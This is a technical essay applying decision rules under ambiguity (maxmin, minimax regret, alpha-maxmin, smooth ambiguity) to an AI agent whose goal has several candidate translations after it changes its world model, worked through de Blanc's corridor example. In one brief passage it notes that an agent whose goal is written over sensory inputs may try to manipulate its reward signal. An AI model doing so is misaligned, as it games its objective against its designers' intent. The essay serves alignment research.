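# Maxmin, minimax regret, alpha-maxmin and smooth ambiguity as decision rules for an AI unsure how to translate its goal

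## An agent with several translations of its goal

Decision theory under ambiguity studies how to choose without reliable probabilities. Over decades, economists and statisticians have developed a handful of rules for such choices, mostly with investors and governments in mind, but an artificial agent can face the same kind of choice. Suppose its designers write its goal in terms of one model of the world, and the agent later adopts a better model in which the goal can be restated in several ways, with nothing to show which is correct. Each restatement, called a *translation*, is a utility function over the new model that could stand in for the old goal. Four rules from economics apply to such an agent: maxmin expected utility, minimax regret, alpha-maxmin and smooth ambiguity. The natural benchmark for all four is plain averaging over the translations.

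### Why a change of model leaves a goal undefined

A world model is an agent's account of how the world works. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, builds it from a probability distribution that links the hidden states of the world to what the agent observes, and a transition rule for how the agent's actions change those states. A utility function assigns a number to each possible state or course of events, and an agent that maximises expected utility picks the act with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The usual defence of expected utility maximisation is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose an agent can rank any two gambles and ranks them without cycles. Suppose also that small changes in probability cause no abrupt reversals in the ranking, and that mixing two gambles with the same third one leaves their order unchanged. Then the agent chooses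 as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function.

The weak spot here is that the theorem takes the list of outcomes as given. A utility function is defined only on the states of the model it was written for. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that uses classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature means the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its utility function is now undefined for every state it believes possible. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things a model contains. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, lists such crises among the difficulties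 of translating between models.

Sometimes nothing in the new model fits the old goal, and Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that the agent then either fails or keeps searching for a match. In other cases, more than one thing fits. The article *Ontology identification* describes an agent built to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond is defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Its designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Once the agent discovers nuclei, "carbon" could mean any nucleus with six protons or only the common kind, and carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts only on the first reading. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who works on extending goals to new situations, said on episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022) that sometimes one extrapolation is clear and sometimes several are possible.

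A designer could avoid having to translate the goal by specifying it in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which remain defined under any change of model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc's own proposal keeps the old utility function $U$ and builds a map $f$ from states of the new model to states of the old one. The agent then values a new state $s$ at $U(f(s))$, the utility of its old counterpart. The map may also be stochastic, in which case it sends $s$ to a probability distribution over old states, and the value of $s$ is the average of $U$ under that distribution.

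The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models have the same structure, $f$ should be exactly one-to-one, and if their structures are nearly the same, $f$ should be nearly one-to-one. De Blanc works with models that have finitely many hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. He introduces a second map $h$, from old states to new ones, and chooses $f$ and $h$ together so that each model can be used to make the other's predictions.

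If we translate a state of the new model into the old model with $f$, use the old model to predict the effect of action $x$, and translate the prediction back with $h$, the result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. That is, $h\,T_0^x f$ should be close to $T_1^x$, where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new. The same should hold when we start from the old model, so $f\,T_1^x h$ should be close to $T_0^x$. The sensor readings also have to agree, which means $A_0 f$ should be close to $A_1$ and $A_1 h$ close to $A_0$.

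De Blanc measures closeness with Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $r$ and an approximation $s$,

$$D(r\,\|\,s)=\sum_z r(z)\log\frac{r(z)}{s(z)},$$

which Levine explains as the mean excess surprise of an observer who believes $s$ while the samples come from $r$. It is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Each column of a matrix is a probability distribution, so de Blanc adds up the divergences column by column and looks for the $f$ and $h$ that minimise

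$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,h\,T_0^x f)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0 f)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,f\,T_1^x h)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1 h).$$

(The paper's printed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term, which would make the matrices impossible to multiply. De Blanc's prose gives the workable version.) De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and concedes that it is not computationally tractable for large models. A more important limitation for what follows is that the quantity to be minimised concerns only prediction and does not include utility.

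### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc tried the method on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it tries to walk past an end, it stays where it is. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns the corridor has five cells.

He searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The search found several local optima, meaning maps that no small change improves. In the best of ten runs, new cells 1 and 2 mapped to old cells 1 and 2 respectively, and new cells 4 and 5 mapped to old cells 3 and 4. The middle cell, new cell 3, mapped to old cell 2 with probability 0.503 and to old cell 3 with probability 0.496.

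The split causes no problem for de Blanc's goal. The new right end maps to the old right end, so the translated utility is 1 there and 0 everywhere else, as intuition suggests. He mentions one other interpretation, in which the agent should stand a step short of the end because the corridor is longer than it expected, but he thinks this is a bit of a stretch.

The ends translate well partly because each has its own sensor reading, whereas old cells 2 and 3 share one. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a related general result in *Natural Latents*. Two models can make identical predictions about some observations and still use quite different hidden variables. A hidden variable in one model is guaranteed to be recoverable from the other if the observations are independent of each other once its value is fixed, and if any one observation is enough to work out that value. The temperature of a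 gas at equilibrium is like this, since every separate chunk of the gas reveals it. The theorem does not strictly cover the corridor, because the two models there make different predictions (walking from end to end takes three steps in one and four in the other). But it points to what old cells 2 and 3 lack, which is an observation that tells them apart.

The split is also nearly even because de Blanc's score stays the same when both corridors are reflected, swapping left and right throughout. Any map that leans toward old cell 2 therefore has a mirror image that leans just as far toward old cell 3 and scores equally well. More runs or a better search could not break this tie, and the slight excess of 0.503 over 0.496 is not evidence about which old cell is right. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This holds at the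 ends, but a round trip from the middle cell returns there with probability only 0.276 and ends in each of its two neighbours with probability about 0.36.

### The corridor decision

A goal about the right end doesn't depend on the ambiguous cell, so this example uses a different goal. Old cell 3 has utility +3, old cell 2 has utility −1, and both ends have utility 0. De Blanc's stochastic map would average the utilities of cells 2 and 3, giving the middle cell a value of 0.503 × (−1) + 0.496 × 3, or about 0.99. The agent would then treat the middle cell exactly like a cell it knew to be worth 0.99.

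That seems hard to justify. The figures 0.503 and 0.496 are the mixing proportions at which the two models predict each other best, as far as the search could tell. They don't measure how likely the designers would have been to count the middle as old cell 2 or as old cell 3 if they had known about the fifth cell. An agent can instead keep two translations, one for each way of counting the middle, and leave open how to combine them.

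| New cell | Old cell, translation 1 | Utility | Old cell, translation 2 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 (middle) | 3 | +3 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | +3 | 3 | +3 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

An agent free to roam could walk to new cell 4, which is worth +3 under both translations, so their disagreement wouldn't matter. In the corridor decision, the agent can only work in the middle cell or wait at an end. Let $x$, between 0 and 1, be the share of its time that the agent spends working. This yields $3x$ under translation 1 and $-x$ under translation 2. *Holding* means doing nothing and leaving the status quo in place; here it means $x = 0$ and yields 0 under both translations. The example assumes that gains and losses are proportional to time worked, and that a unit of utility means the same under both translations. The second assumption is easy to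 accept here because both translations take their scale from one old utility function, but it may be much harder to accept elsewhere.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, treats choices of this kind as the basic difficulty of deciding under uncertainty. When one act is better in one state of the world and a second act is better in the other, a chooser who does not know the true state cannot, as a matter of logic, maximise welfare. The chooser can only look for a reasonable way to choose. Decision theorists agree on discarding dominated acts, those for which some other act does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. That does not help here, because a higher $x$ is always better under translation 1 and always worse under translation 2, so no value of $x$ dominates another.

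### Ambiguity and the rules for it

The agent has no probability that translation 1 is correct. *Ambiguity*, or Knightian uncertainty, is uncertainty for which the agent has no single reliable probability distribution. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the two terms interchangeably. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between known and unknown probabilities back at least to the economist Frank Knight in 1921. Manski describes the condition as one in which the decision maker does not find it credible to place any subjective distribution on the unknowns.

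Theorists have long disputed whether a rational chooser can ever be in that condition. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone who accepts certain axioms must act as if they were using a single probability distribution. Daniel Ellsberg replied in 1961 with the example of an urn of 90 balls, 30 of them red and the other 60 black or yellow in unknown proportions. A sensible person might prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires the probability of black to be below one third and the second requires it to be above. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, defends such preferences as reasonable as well as common, at least when the stakes are high. Dembo and colleagues studied portfolio choices made by 154 subjects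 and found that a rule of the alpha-maxmin type was the better fit for 42.9 percent of the subjects and a single distribution for 44.8 percent.

Formenti distinguishes ambiguity from misspecification, the possibility that the truth lies outside the list of candidates. The corridor decision stipulates that one of the two translations is correct, so it involves only ambiguity. A real agent would have less reason to trust its list, and might never gain more. The post *Reward splintering for AI design* considers goals with several possible extrapolations when there is nothing more to learn about them, and suggests taking "a conservative mix of them all". Each rule below makes that phrase precise in a different way.

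- Under averaging, the agent takes the act with the highest weighted average utility across the translations.
- Under maxmin expected utility, it takes the act whose worst expected utility, over the translations or over a set of weights, is highest.
- Under minimax regret, it takes the act whose largest regret over all translations is smallest, where *regret* under one translation is the best achievable utility minus the utility of the act chosen.
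- Under alpha-maxmin, it takes the act with the highest score, the score being alpha times the act's worst value plus (1 minus alpha) times its best value.
- Under smooth ambiguity, it passes each translation's expected utility through a concave function phi before averaging, so that bad translations count for more.

These rules can rank acts differently even in simple payoff tables. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of such criteria, gives an example with four acts. Minimax regret ranks one of them first, while the Hurwicz criterion, the simplest form of alpha-maxmin, ranks it third when alpha is one half. The review also notes that minimax regret is the only classical criterion whose score for an act depends on which other acts are available.

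Averaging and smooth ambiguity need *weights*, the probabilities assigned to the translations, which are one half each in the corridor decision. The mirror symmetry of the corridors is little evidence of what the designers meant, so it gives little support for equal weights. Formenti reports a relevant objection by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, that a principle of equal weights cannot distinguish a symmetry that rests on evidence from one that comes from ignorance.

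### Measuring action and loss

The first measure of how much action a rule permits is the $x$ it chooses, but two rules may choose the same $x$ at these stakes and differ at others. The second measure therefore replaces +3 and −1 with a gain $G$ and a loss $L$ per unit of time worked, and is the lowest odds $G/L$ at which the rule chooses an $x$ above zero. The corridor decision has odds of 3 to 1, so an agent whose rule starts to act at 2 to 1 would do some work there, while one whose rule starts at 10 to 1 would do none.

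The first measure of value lost is *worst-case regret*, an act's largest regret under any translation. If the agent works half the time, it gets 1.5 under translation 1, where full-time work would have brought 3, so its regret is 1.5. Under translation 2 it gets −0.5, where holding would have brought 0, so its regret is 0.5. Its worst-case regret is therefore 1.5. The second measure is *average shortfall*, how far an act's weighted average utility falls below the best attainable average.

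Each measure favors one of the rules by definition. Minimax regret has the lowest possible worst-case regret, and averaging has an average shortfall of zero, so ranking the rules on either measure alone would decide the winner in advance. The more informative figures are the average shortfall of minimax regret, the worst-case regret of averaging, and both measures for the other rules. Average shortfall has the further weakness that it depends on the weights. An agent with no probabilities for its translations can calculate its worst-case regret, but to calculate its average shortfall it must first adopt weights it has no grounds to trust.

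## Making utilities comparable across translations

The corridor decision assumes that a unit of utility means the same under both translations. Economists who study ambiguity rarely need such an assumption, because in most of their theories the chooser has one utility function and is unsure only how likely each state of the world is. The agent in the corridor can predict the results of its acts but doesn't know what they are worth.

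### One forecast and several utility functions

In the maxmin theory that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989, the chooser has a single utility function $u$ and a set $C$ of probability distributions over states. An act $f$ leads to the outcome $f(s)$ in state $s$, and its score is

$$\min_{P\in C}\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

The agent in the corridor has one forecast $p$ and a utility function $u_i$ for each translation $i$, so its maxmin score is

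$$\min_i\sum_s p(s)\,u_i(f(s)).$$

One way to close the gap is to make the translation part of the state. A state then specifies both how the world is and which translation is correct, so uncertainty about the goal becomes uncertainty about the state. But the value of an outcome, such as time spent in the middle cell, now depends on the state in which it occurs.

Savage's theorem excludes this by assumption. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) explain in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that his separation of beliefs from tastes requires *state independence*, meaning that the utility of an outcome is the same in every state. Without it, choices no longer reveal probabilities. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows for two states that any probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits the same preferences if the utilities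 change to compensate. In the corridor, equal weights on $3x$ and $-x$ rank acts exactly as weights of 10/11 and 1/11 do on $3x$ and $-10x$, because the weighted gain is three times the weighted loss in both cases. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes identifying beliefs and identifying relative marginal utilities as dual problems that are solved together. A weight on a translation therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes that translation's scale.

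Benavoli and colleagues drop state independence and have the machine learn the utility of whole acts from a human's choices. That may work for an assistant with a human to observe, but an agent with only its old goal has no human choices to learn from. In *Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility*, Hill (2019) treats imprecise beliefs and state-dependent utility as violations of different standard axioms, which suggests that a theory built for imprecise beliefs won't automatically cover utilities that vary with the state.

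Castagnoli, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2003), in *Expected Utility with Multiple Priors*, derive maxmin over a family of utility functions from axioms about preferences. The functions must all agree on a set of reference outcomes, and every act must rank between two of those outcomes. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory is a special case.

The corridor meets the condition because both translations assign −1 to cell 2 and +3 to cell 4, and the disputed middle cell is always worth one of those two values. Many goals will have no such shared values, and then the numbers in each translation are set partly by convention.

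### Multiplying one translation by 10

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the preferences it expresses, much as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. An agent certain of translation 2 would make the same choices after either change, but an agent unsure between two translations may not.

Multiply translation 2 by 10 and leave translation 1 alone. Working now yields $3x$ under translation 1 and $-10x$ under translation 2. With equal weights, the average changes from $x$ to $-3.5x$, and the averaging agent switches from full-time work to holding. (Any factor above 3 would have done it.)

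Under minimax regret, the agent chooses $x$ so that its regret under translation 1, $3(1-x)$, equals its regret under translation 2, which has risen from $x$ to $10x$. Its choice falls from $x=0.75$ to $x=3/13$, or about 0.23. Puppe and Schlag (2007), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, make the general point that minimax regret requires comparability across states even though it uses only differences within them. The alpha-maxmin agent used to work if alpha was below 0.75, and now works only if alpha is below 3/13.

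The maxmin agent holds at either scale, since any amount of work has a negative worst value. In other cases, rescaling can change its choice. Suppose job A yields 3 under translation 1 and 1 under translation 2, while job B yields 2 under both. The worst values are 1 for job A and 2 for job B, so the agent takes job B. If translation 2's utilities are multiplied by 10, they become 10 for job A and 20 for job B. The worst values are then 3 and 2, so the agent takes job A.

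Multiplying *both* translations by 10 doesn't change the choice under maxmin, minimax regret or alpha-maxmin, but it can under smooth ambiguity. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, lists this invariance among the axioms that all the classical criteria satisfy. To see how smooth ambiguity differs, take the exponential function $\phi(u)=-e^{-\theta u}$, where a larger $\theta$ means more caution. With equal weights and the original numbers, the agent works $\ln 3/(4\theta)$ of the time, which is 0.27 when $\theta=1$. If both translations are multiplied by 10, it works a tenth as much. Because $\theta$ is measured per unit of utility, a designer can't choose it sensibly before choosing the unit.

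### Adding 10 to one translation

If we return to the original numbers and add 10 to every utility under translation 2, working yields $3x$ under translation 1 and $10-x$ under translation 2. The averaging agent still works full time, because the average utility of every act rises by 5. Minimax regret still gives $x=0.75$, because the best achievable utility under translation 2 also rises by 10, which leaves every regret unchanged.

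The maxmin agent switches from holding to working full time. Translation 1 never yields more than 3 and translation 2 never yields less than 9, so the worst value is always $3x$. With a smaller constant $c$ between 0 and 4, the agent works $c/4$ of the time.

Alpha-maxmin behaves even more strangely. After the shift, the score is $3\alpha x+(1-\alpha)(10-x)$, which increases with $x$ only if alpha exceeds 0.25. Before the shift, an agent with alpha at 0.1 worked and one with alpha at 0.9 held. Their choices are now reversed, so the agent with the higher alpha, which normally means more caution, is the one that works.

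Puppe and Schlag trace the trouble with maxmin to payoff ranges that don't overlap. If every payoff in one state is lower than every payoff in another, a maxmin chooser in effect plans only for the low state. The usual axioms for maxmin, due to John Milnor, don't require this, since a rule that ignores the low state also satisfies them. If the ranges overlap, maxmin is the only rule that satisfies both Milnor's axioms and one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. Each original translation has payoffs from −1 to +3 over the five cells, so the ranges overlap completely. After the shift, translation 2's payoffs run from 9 to 13, and the ranges no longer overlap.

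Whether a good rule should ignore such shifts is disputed. The TU Delft slides call this requirement bonus invariance, on the idea that a windfall or penalty from nature shouldn't affect the chooser's decision. Puppe and Schlag find little intuitive appeal in it. Their doubt seems fair for ordinary payoffs, since someone who will be rich in one state has good reason to worry more about the other states. But a constant added to a translation is a change of notation rather than a windfall, so it gives the agent no reason to behave differently.

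Ignoring shifts has a price, however. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates a theorem of Milnor's about rules with four properties:

- The rule ranks acts without regard to what else is on offer.
- It never selects an act that is worse than some alternative in every state.
- It gives the same answer when the states are relabeled.
- It gives the same answer when a constant is added in one state.

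Averaging with equal weights is the only such rule. Minimax regret can also ignore shifts, but only because its ranking depends on which other options are available.

### Exponential smooth ambiguity: a shift as a change of weights

For exponential $\phi$, we can calculate exactly what a shift does. Let $w_2$ be the weight on translation 2, and add $c$ to its utility:

$$w_2\,\phi(u+c)=-w_2\,e^{-\theta(u+c)}=\left(w_2\,e^{-\theta c}\right)\phi(u).$$

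Adding $c$ is therefore equivalent to multiplying the weight on translation 2 by $e^{-\theta c}$ and then rescaling both weights so that they sum to 1. With $\theta=1$ and $c=10$, a weight of one half becomes about 1 in 22,000, and the agent goes from working 0.27 of the time to working full time. Even if its designers had argued carefully for equal weights, the agent could almost ignore translation 2 because someone chose a different zero point for that translation's utility.

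In this example, each added unit raises $x$ by a quarter until $x$ reaches 1, as under maxmin. Subtracting has the opposite effect, and subtracting $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, changes the weights to one quarter and three quarters, which is enough to make the agent hold.

Multiplication affects averaging in the same way. Multiplying translation 2's utilities by 10 has the same effect as raising its weight from 1/2 to 10/11. For other curved choices of $\phi$, a shift can also change the decision, but generally no single change of weights has the same effect for all acts.

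### Zero at the status quo

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed choosing the constants so that the expected status quo is worth zero under every candidate utility function. The corridor decision already follows this convention. Because the convention prevents shifting one translation's utilities by a constant, it also prevents the reversals in maxmin and alpha-maxmin.

Setting the status quo to zero in every translation lets a maxmin agent check whether some act beats the status quo under all of them, and the answer is the same in any units. If several acts pass, as jobs A and B do, the choice among them still depends on the units, which are not yet fixed. The agent may then spend most of its effort on a translation whose utility is hard to raise above zero.

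The convention also gives the status quo a special standing it may not deserve. Suppose the agent was already working full time when it learned of the fifth cell, and will go on working unless it decides otherwise. Relative to that status quo, stopping loses 3 under translation 1 and gains 1 under translation 2. A maxmin agent would therefore keep working, even though it would have refused to start given the same two translations.

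People seem to show a similar attachment to what they have, valuing a thing more once they own it. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) attributes this endowment effect to caution combined with uncertainty about which utility to use. The effect may be harmless in a person, but in an agent it means that the designers' choice of baseline can determine what the agent does.

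### Equal ranges

A designer can also fix the units by rescaling each translation's utilities until the gap between its best and worst options is the same for all of them. Economists call this the zero-one rule, and Ted Lockhart proposed a version for people unsure which moral theory is correct. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes narrow methods, which equalise the theories within each decision, from broad ones, which equalise them across all the decisions the chooser might face.

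Narrow and broad equal ranges give very different results in the corridor. Within the decision, utility runs from 0 to 3 under translation 1 and from −1 to 0 under translation 2. Narrow equal ranges, with zero still at holding, turn these into $+x$ and $-x$. The averaging agent becomes indifferent between all values of $x$, and the minimax regret agent works half the time. Narrow ranges would turn any gain and loss into +1 and −1, so they discard the information in the odds $G/L$. Broad equal ranges over the five cells change nothing, because both translations already run from −1 to +3.

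Narrow methods can also give an agent cyclic preferences. When the agent averages with equal weights and has only two options, equal ranges give an equal vote to every translation that prefers one option to the other. Three translations can then produce the cycle familiar from majority voting, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The paper on statistical normalization shows that every narrow statistical method of this kind can generate cycles.

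The paper objects to the broad version because two extreme options determine the whole scale. In its example, Sophie has 1 percent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 percent in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Giving both theories equal ranges makes one lie as bad under the ban as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism. Sophie should then refuse to lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

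The paper tentatively prefers to equalise variances, which depend on all the options. If we count the five cells equally, the variances are 2.8 for translation 1 and 2.16 for translation 2, so we multiply translation 2's utilities by 1.14. The loss from working becomes 1.14, and minimax regret gives $x=0.72$. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* defines another method, which equalises the gap between the maximum and the mean. It multiplies translation 2's utilities by 0.71, and minimax regret gives $x=0.81$. The differences are small here, but the two methods rescale translation 2 in opposite directions.

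These methods all assume that each candidate deserves equal influence. The paper on statistical normalization considers the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so if little is at stake under some theory, the scale should reflect that. This objection seems stronger for translations, which are guesses about a single goal and have no interests of their own. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, there is also a tradeoff between two desirable properties. No normalisation can both yield Pareto outcomes (those that cannot be improved for one utility function without a loss for another) and be independent of irrelevant alternatives, unless one utility function dictates the result.

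### A shared currency

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, avoid comparing utilities at all. Their chooser faces lotteries over money and has a set $W$ of possible utility functions. For each function $v$ she finds the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that is exactly as good as the lottery. She then values the lottery $p$ at the lowest of these sums:

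$$V(p)=\inf_{v\in W}v^{-1}\!\left(E_p[v]\right).$$

Someone offered an even chance of \$0 or \$10,000 might find certainty equivalents from \$3,500 to \$4,500 plausible. A cautious chooser would use the lowest and pay at most \$3,500. Replacing a utility function $v$ with $av+b$, for positive $a$, changes the expected utility but not the certainty equivalent, because the inverse function undoes the change, so the rule gives the same result. By contrast, under a rule that Fabio Maccheroni studied in 2002, the chooser takes the lowest expected utility without converting it into money, and even a sure sum has several valuations.

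Cautious expected utility requires every function in $W$ to increase with money. In the corridor, time spent working in the middle cell can't take the place of money, because the translations disagree about whether more of it is better. But they agree on the values of cells 2 and 4. Let $s$ be the share of time spent in cell 4, with the rest spent in cell 2. This mix is worth $4s-1$ under both translations, and holding is equivalent to $s=1/4$. Working for a share $x$ of the time is equivalent to $s=(1+3x)/4$ under translation 1 and $s=(1-x)/4$ under translation 2. The lower of these two values is greatest at $x=0$, so the cautious agent holds.

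Multiplying translation 2's utilities by 10, or adding 10 to them, changes the values of cells 2 and 4 as well as the middle cell, so the equivalents stay the same. Work raises $s$ by $3x/4$ under translation 1 and lowers it by $x/4$ under translation 2, which restores the odds of 3 to 1. The other rules would give their original answers if they used $s$ in place of utility, with $\theta$ now measured per unit of $s$.

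Using a currency in this way assumes that a given amount of it counts equally under every translation, and the choice of currency can decide the outcome. Suppose an agent must promote wellbeing and doesn't know whether its designers meant the total or the average. The paper on statistical normalization compares these two as moral theories. If the stakes are set equal for both theories in worlds with one person, total wellbeing prevails in nearly every real decision about population, even when the average has much more weight. If they are set equal in worlds with $10^{100}$ people, the average prevails instead. Neither theory provides a reason to choose one of these scales over the other. The corridor is easier because the translations differ only on the middle cell, and every other cell supports the same scale.

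### Which rule survives which change

The figures below use $\theta=1$ and equal weights for averaging and smooth ambiguity. Maxmin gives the same answer after the multiplication only because the worst value of working is always negative here. In general, neither change affects the shared-currency rule's answer.

| Rule | Original numbers | Translation 2 times 10 | Translation 2 plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
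| Averaging | $x=1$ | $x=0$ | $x=1$ |
| Maxmin | $x=0$ | $x=0$ | $x=1$ |
| Minimax regret | $x=0.75$ | $x=0.23$ | $x=0.75$ |
| Alpha-maxmin | works if alpha < 0.75 | works if alpha < 0.23 | works if alpha > 0.25 |
| Smooth ambiguity, exponential phi | $x=0.27$ | $x=0$ | $x=1$ |
| Lowest equivalent in a shared currency | $x=0$ | $x=0$ | $x=0$ |

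## Maxmin expected utility: choosing for the worst translation

In the corridor decision, a maxmin agent holds if it takes the worst case over only the two translations themselves. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule takes the worst case over a set of probability distributions instead, and if that set is narrow enough, the agent works full time.

### Two axioms about mixing

Once the translations share a scale, a set of distributions over them is a set $C$ of weights. Let $w$ be the weight on translation 1, and let $u_1(f)$ and $u_2(f)$ be the expected utilities of act $f$ under the two translations. The score of $f$ is

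$$V(f)=\min_{w\in C}\left[w\,u_1(f)+(1-w)\,u_2(f)\right].$$

If $C$ contains a single weight, the rule is the same as averaging. If it contains every weight from 0 to 1, the minimum falls at one end, so the score is the act's worst utility over the bare translations.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms acts as if it were using a rule of this form. These axioms differ from those for expected utility in one place, as Epstein and Schneider (2010) point out in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets*. Maxmin replaces independence, the condition on mixing gambles in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, with two weaker conditions.

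The first, *uncertainty aversion*, requires an agent that is indifferent between two acts to find any mixture of them at least as good as either. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, give the example of one act that pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and another that pays the reverse. Someone who knows nothing about the states may be indifferent between the two acts, but an equal mixture of them pays 1/2 in either state.

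A similar hedge could work in the corridor, because maxmin penalises only the ambiguity that remains in the whole plan. Suppose there is also a mirror job, which yields −1 under translation 1 and +3 under translation 2. Each job has a worst case of −1, so a maxmin agent refuses either one on its own. But if it divides its time equally between them, it gets 1 under either translation, so it works full time.

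The second condition is *certainty independence*. Mixing each of two acts with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, must not change how they rank, since a sure outcome can't hedge anything. Epstein and Schneider give the example of someone who values an ambiguous bet at some sum of cash. She should put the same value on a coin toss that gives her either the bet or that sum.

Certainty independence explains why maxmin gives all-or-nothing answers in the corridor. Holding is worth 0 under both translations, so working a share $x$ of the time mixes full-time work with a sure outcome. If full-time work is as good as a sure gain of $c$, part-time work is as good as a sure gain of $xc$. The agent therefore works full time when $c$ is positive and not at all when $c$ is negative. Unlike a minimax regret agent, it never has a reason to choose $x = 0.75$.

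### Holding at any odds

Over the bare translations, working scores $\min(3x,-x)=-x$, which is highest at $x=0$. With a gain of $G$ and a loss of $L$ per unit of time, the score is $-Lx$ for every positive $L$, so the agent holds at any finite odds, even if $G$ is a million and $L$ is one.

Holding has a worst-case regret of 3 and, with equal weights, an average shortfall of 1. Averaging chooses full-time work, which does better on both measures, with a worst-case regret of 1 and no average shortfall. The gap widens as $G$ rises, because the regret from holding is $G$ while the loss it prevents stays at $L$.

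### A set of weights

If the agent puts weight $w$ on translation 1, working has an average of $3wx-(1-w)x=(4w-1)x$. Let $w$ range from 0.3 to 0.7. The worst average is then $+0.2x$, and the agent works full time. If $w$ ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, the worst average is $-0.2x$, and it holds. Only the lower end of the range matters here, and the switch comes at 1/4. For a general gain and loss, an agent whose lowest weight is $w_{\min}$ works if

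$$\frac{G}{L}>\frac{1-w_{\min}}{w_{\min}}.$$

One way to build such a set is $\varepsilon$-contamination, which starts from a reference distribution and mixes in any other distribution with weight $\varepsilon$. Epstein and Schneider show that an act's score is $(1-\varepsilon)$ times its expected utility under the reference distribution plus $\varepsilon$ times its worst expected utility. With equal weights as the reference, full-time work in the corridor scores $1-2\varepsilon$. The range from 0.3 to 0.7 corresponds to $\varepsilon=0.4$, and the range from 0.2 to 0.8 to $\varepsilon=0.6$. As $\varepsilon$ rises from 0 to 1, the agent moves from averaging to maxmin over the bare translations.

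Critics sometimes call maxmin paranoid. Epstein and Schneider reply that this criticism assumes the set must contain every logically possible distribution, which the theory doesn't require. Someone who faces an urn of unknown composition may consistently put the probability of red between one third and two thirds. Epstein and Schneider add that nobody has derived extreme behaviour from the axioms.

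That reply is convincing for people, whose sets of weights economists infer from their choices. As Gilboa and colleagues note, an inferred set needn't match any body of evidence. A new agent has made no choices, so its designers have to supply the set. In the corridor example, they would need a reason to put the lower limit at 0.3 rather than 0.2, and the mirror symmetry of the two corridors provides none. A set of weights is less arbitrary than a single weight, but the decision can still depend on a limit that nobody can justify.

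### The band of inaction

Now suppose that, besides taking or leaving the project, the agent can do the opposite job, which yields −3 under translation 1 and +1 under translation 2. Suppose also that ordinary work costs a fee $p$ per unit of time and the opposite job pays $p$, in something that both translations value equally. Let $a$ and $b$ be the lowest and highest average values of ordinary work over the set of weights.

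Ordinary work now has a worst average of $a-p$. The opposite job has a worst average of $p-b$, because the weights that give ordinary work its highest average give the opposite job its lowest. The agent works if $p<a$, does the opposite if $p>b$, and holds if $p$ lies between $a$ and $b$.

| Weight on translation 1 | Works if the fee is below | Does the opposite if the pay is above | Choice of $x$ with no fee | Lowest odds at which it works |
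|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 2.33 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 to 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | none |

A negative fee is a payment for working. The band is always four times as wide as the range of weights, and for an averaging agent it is a single point.

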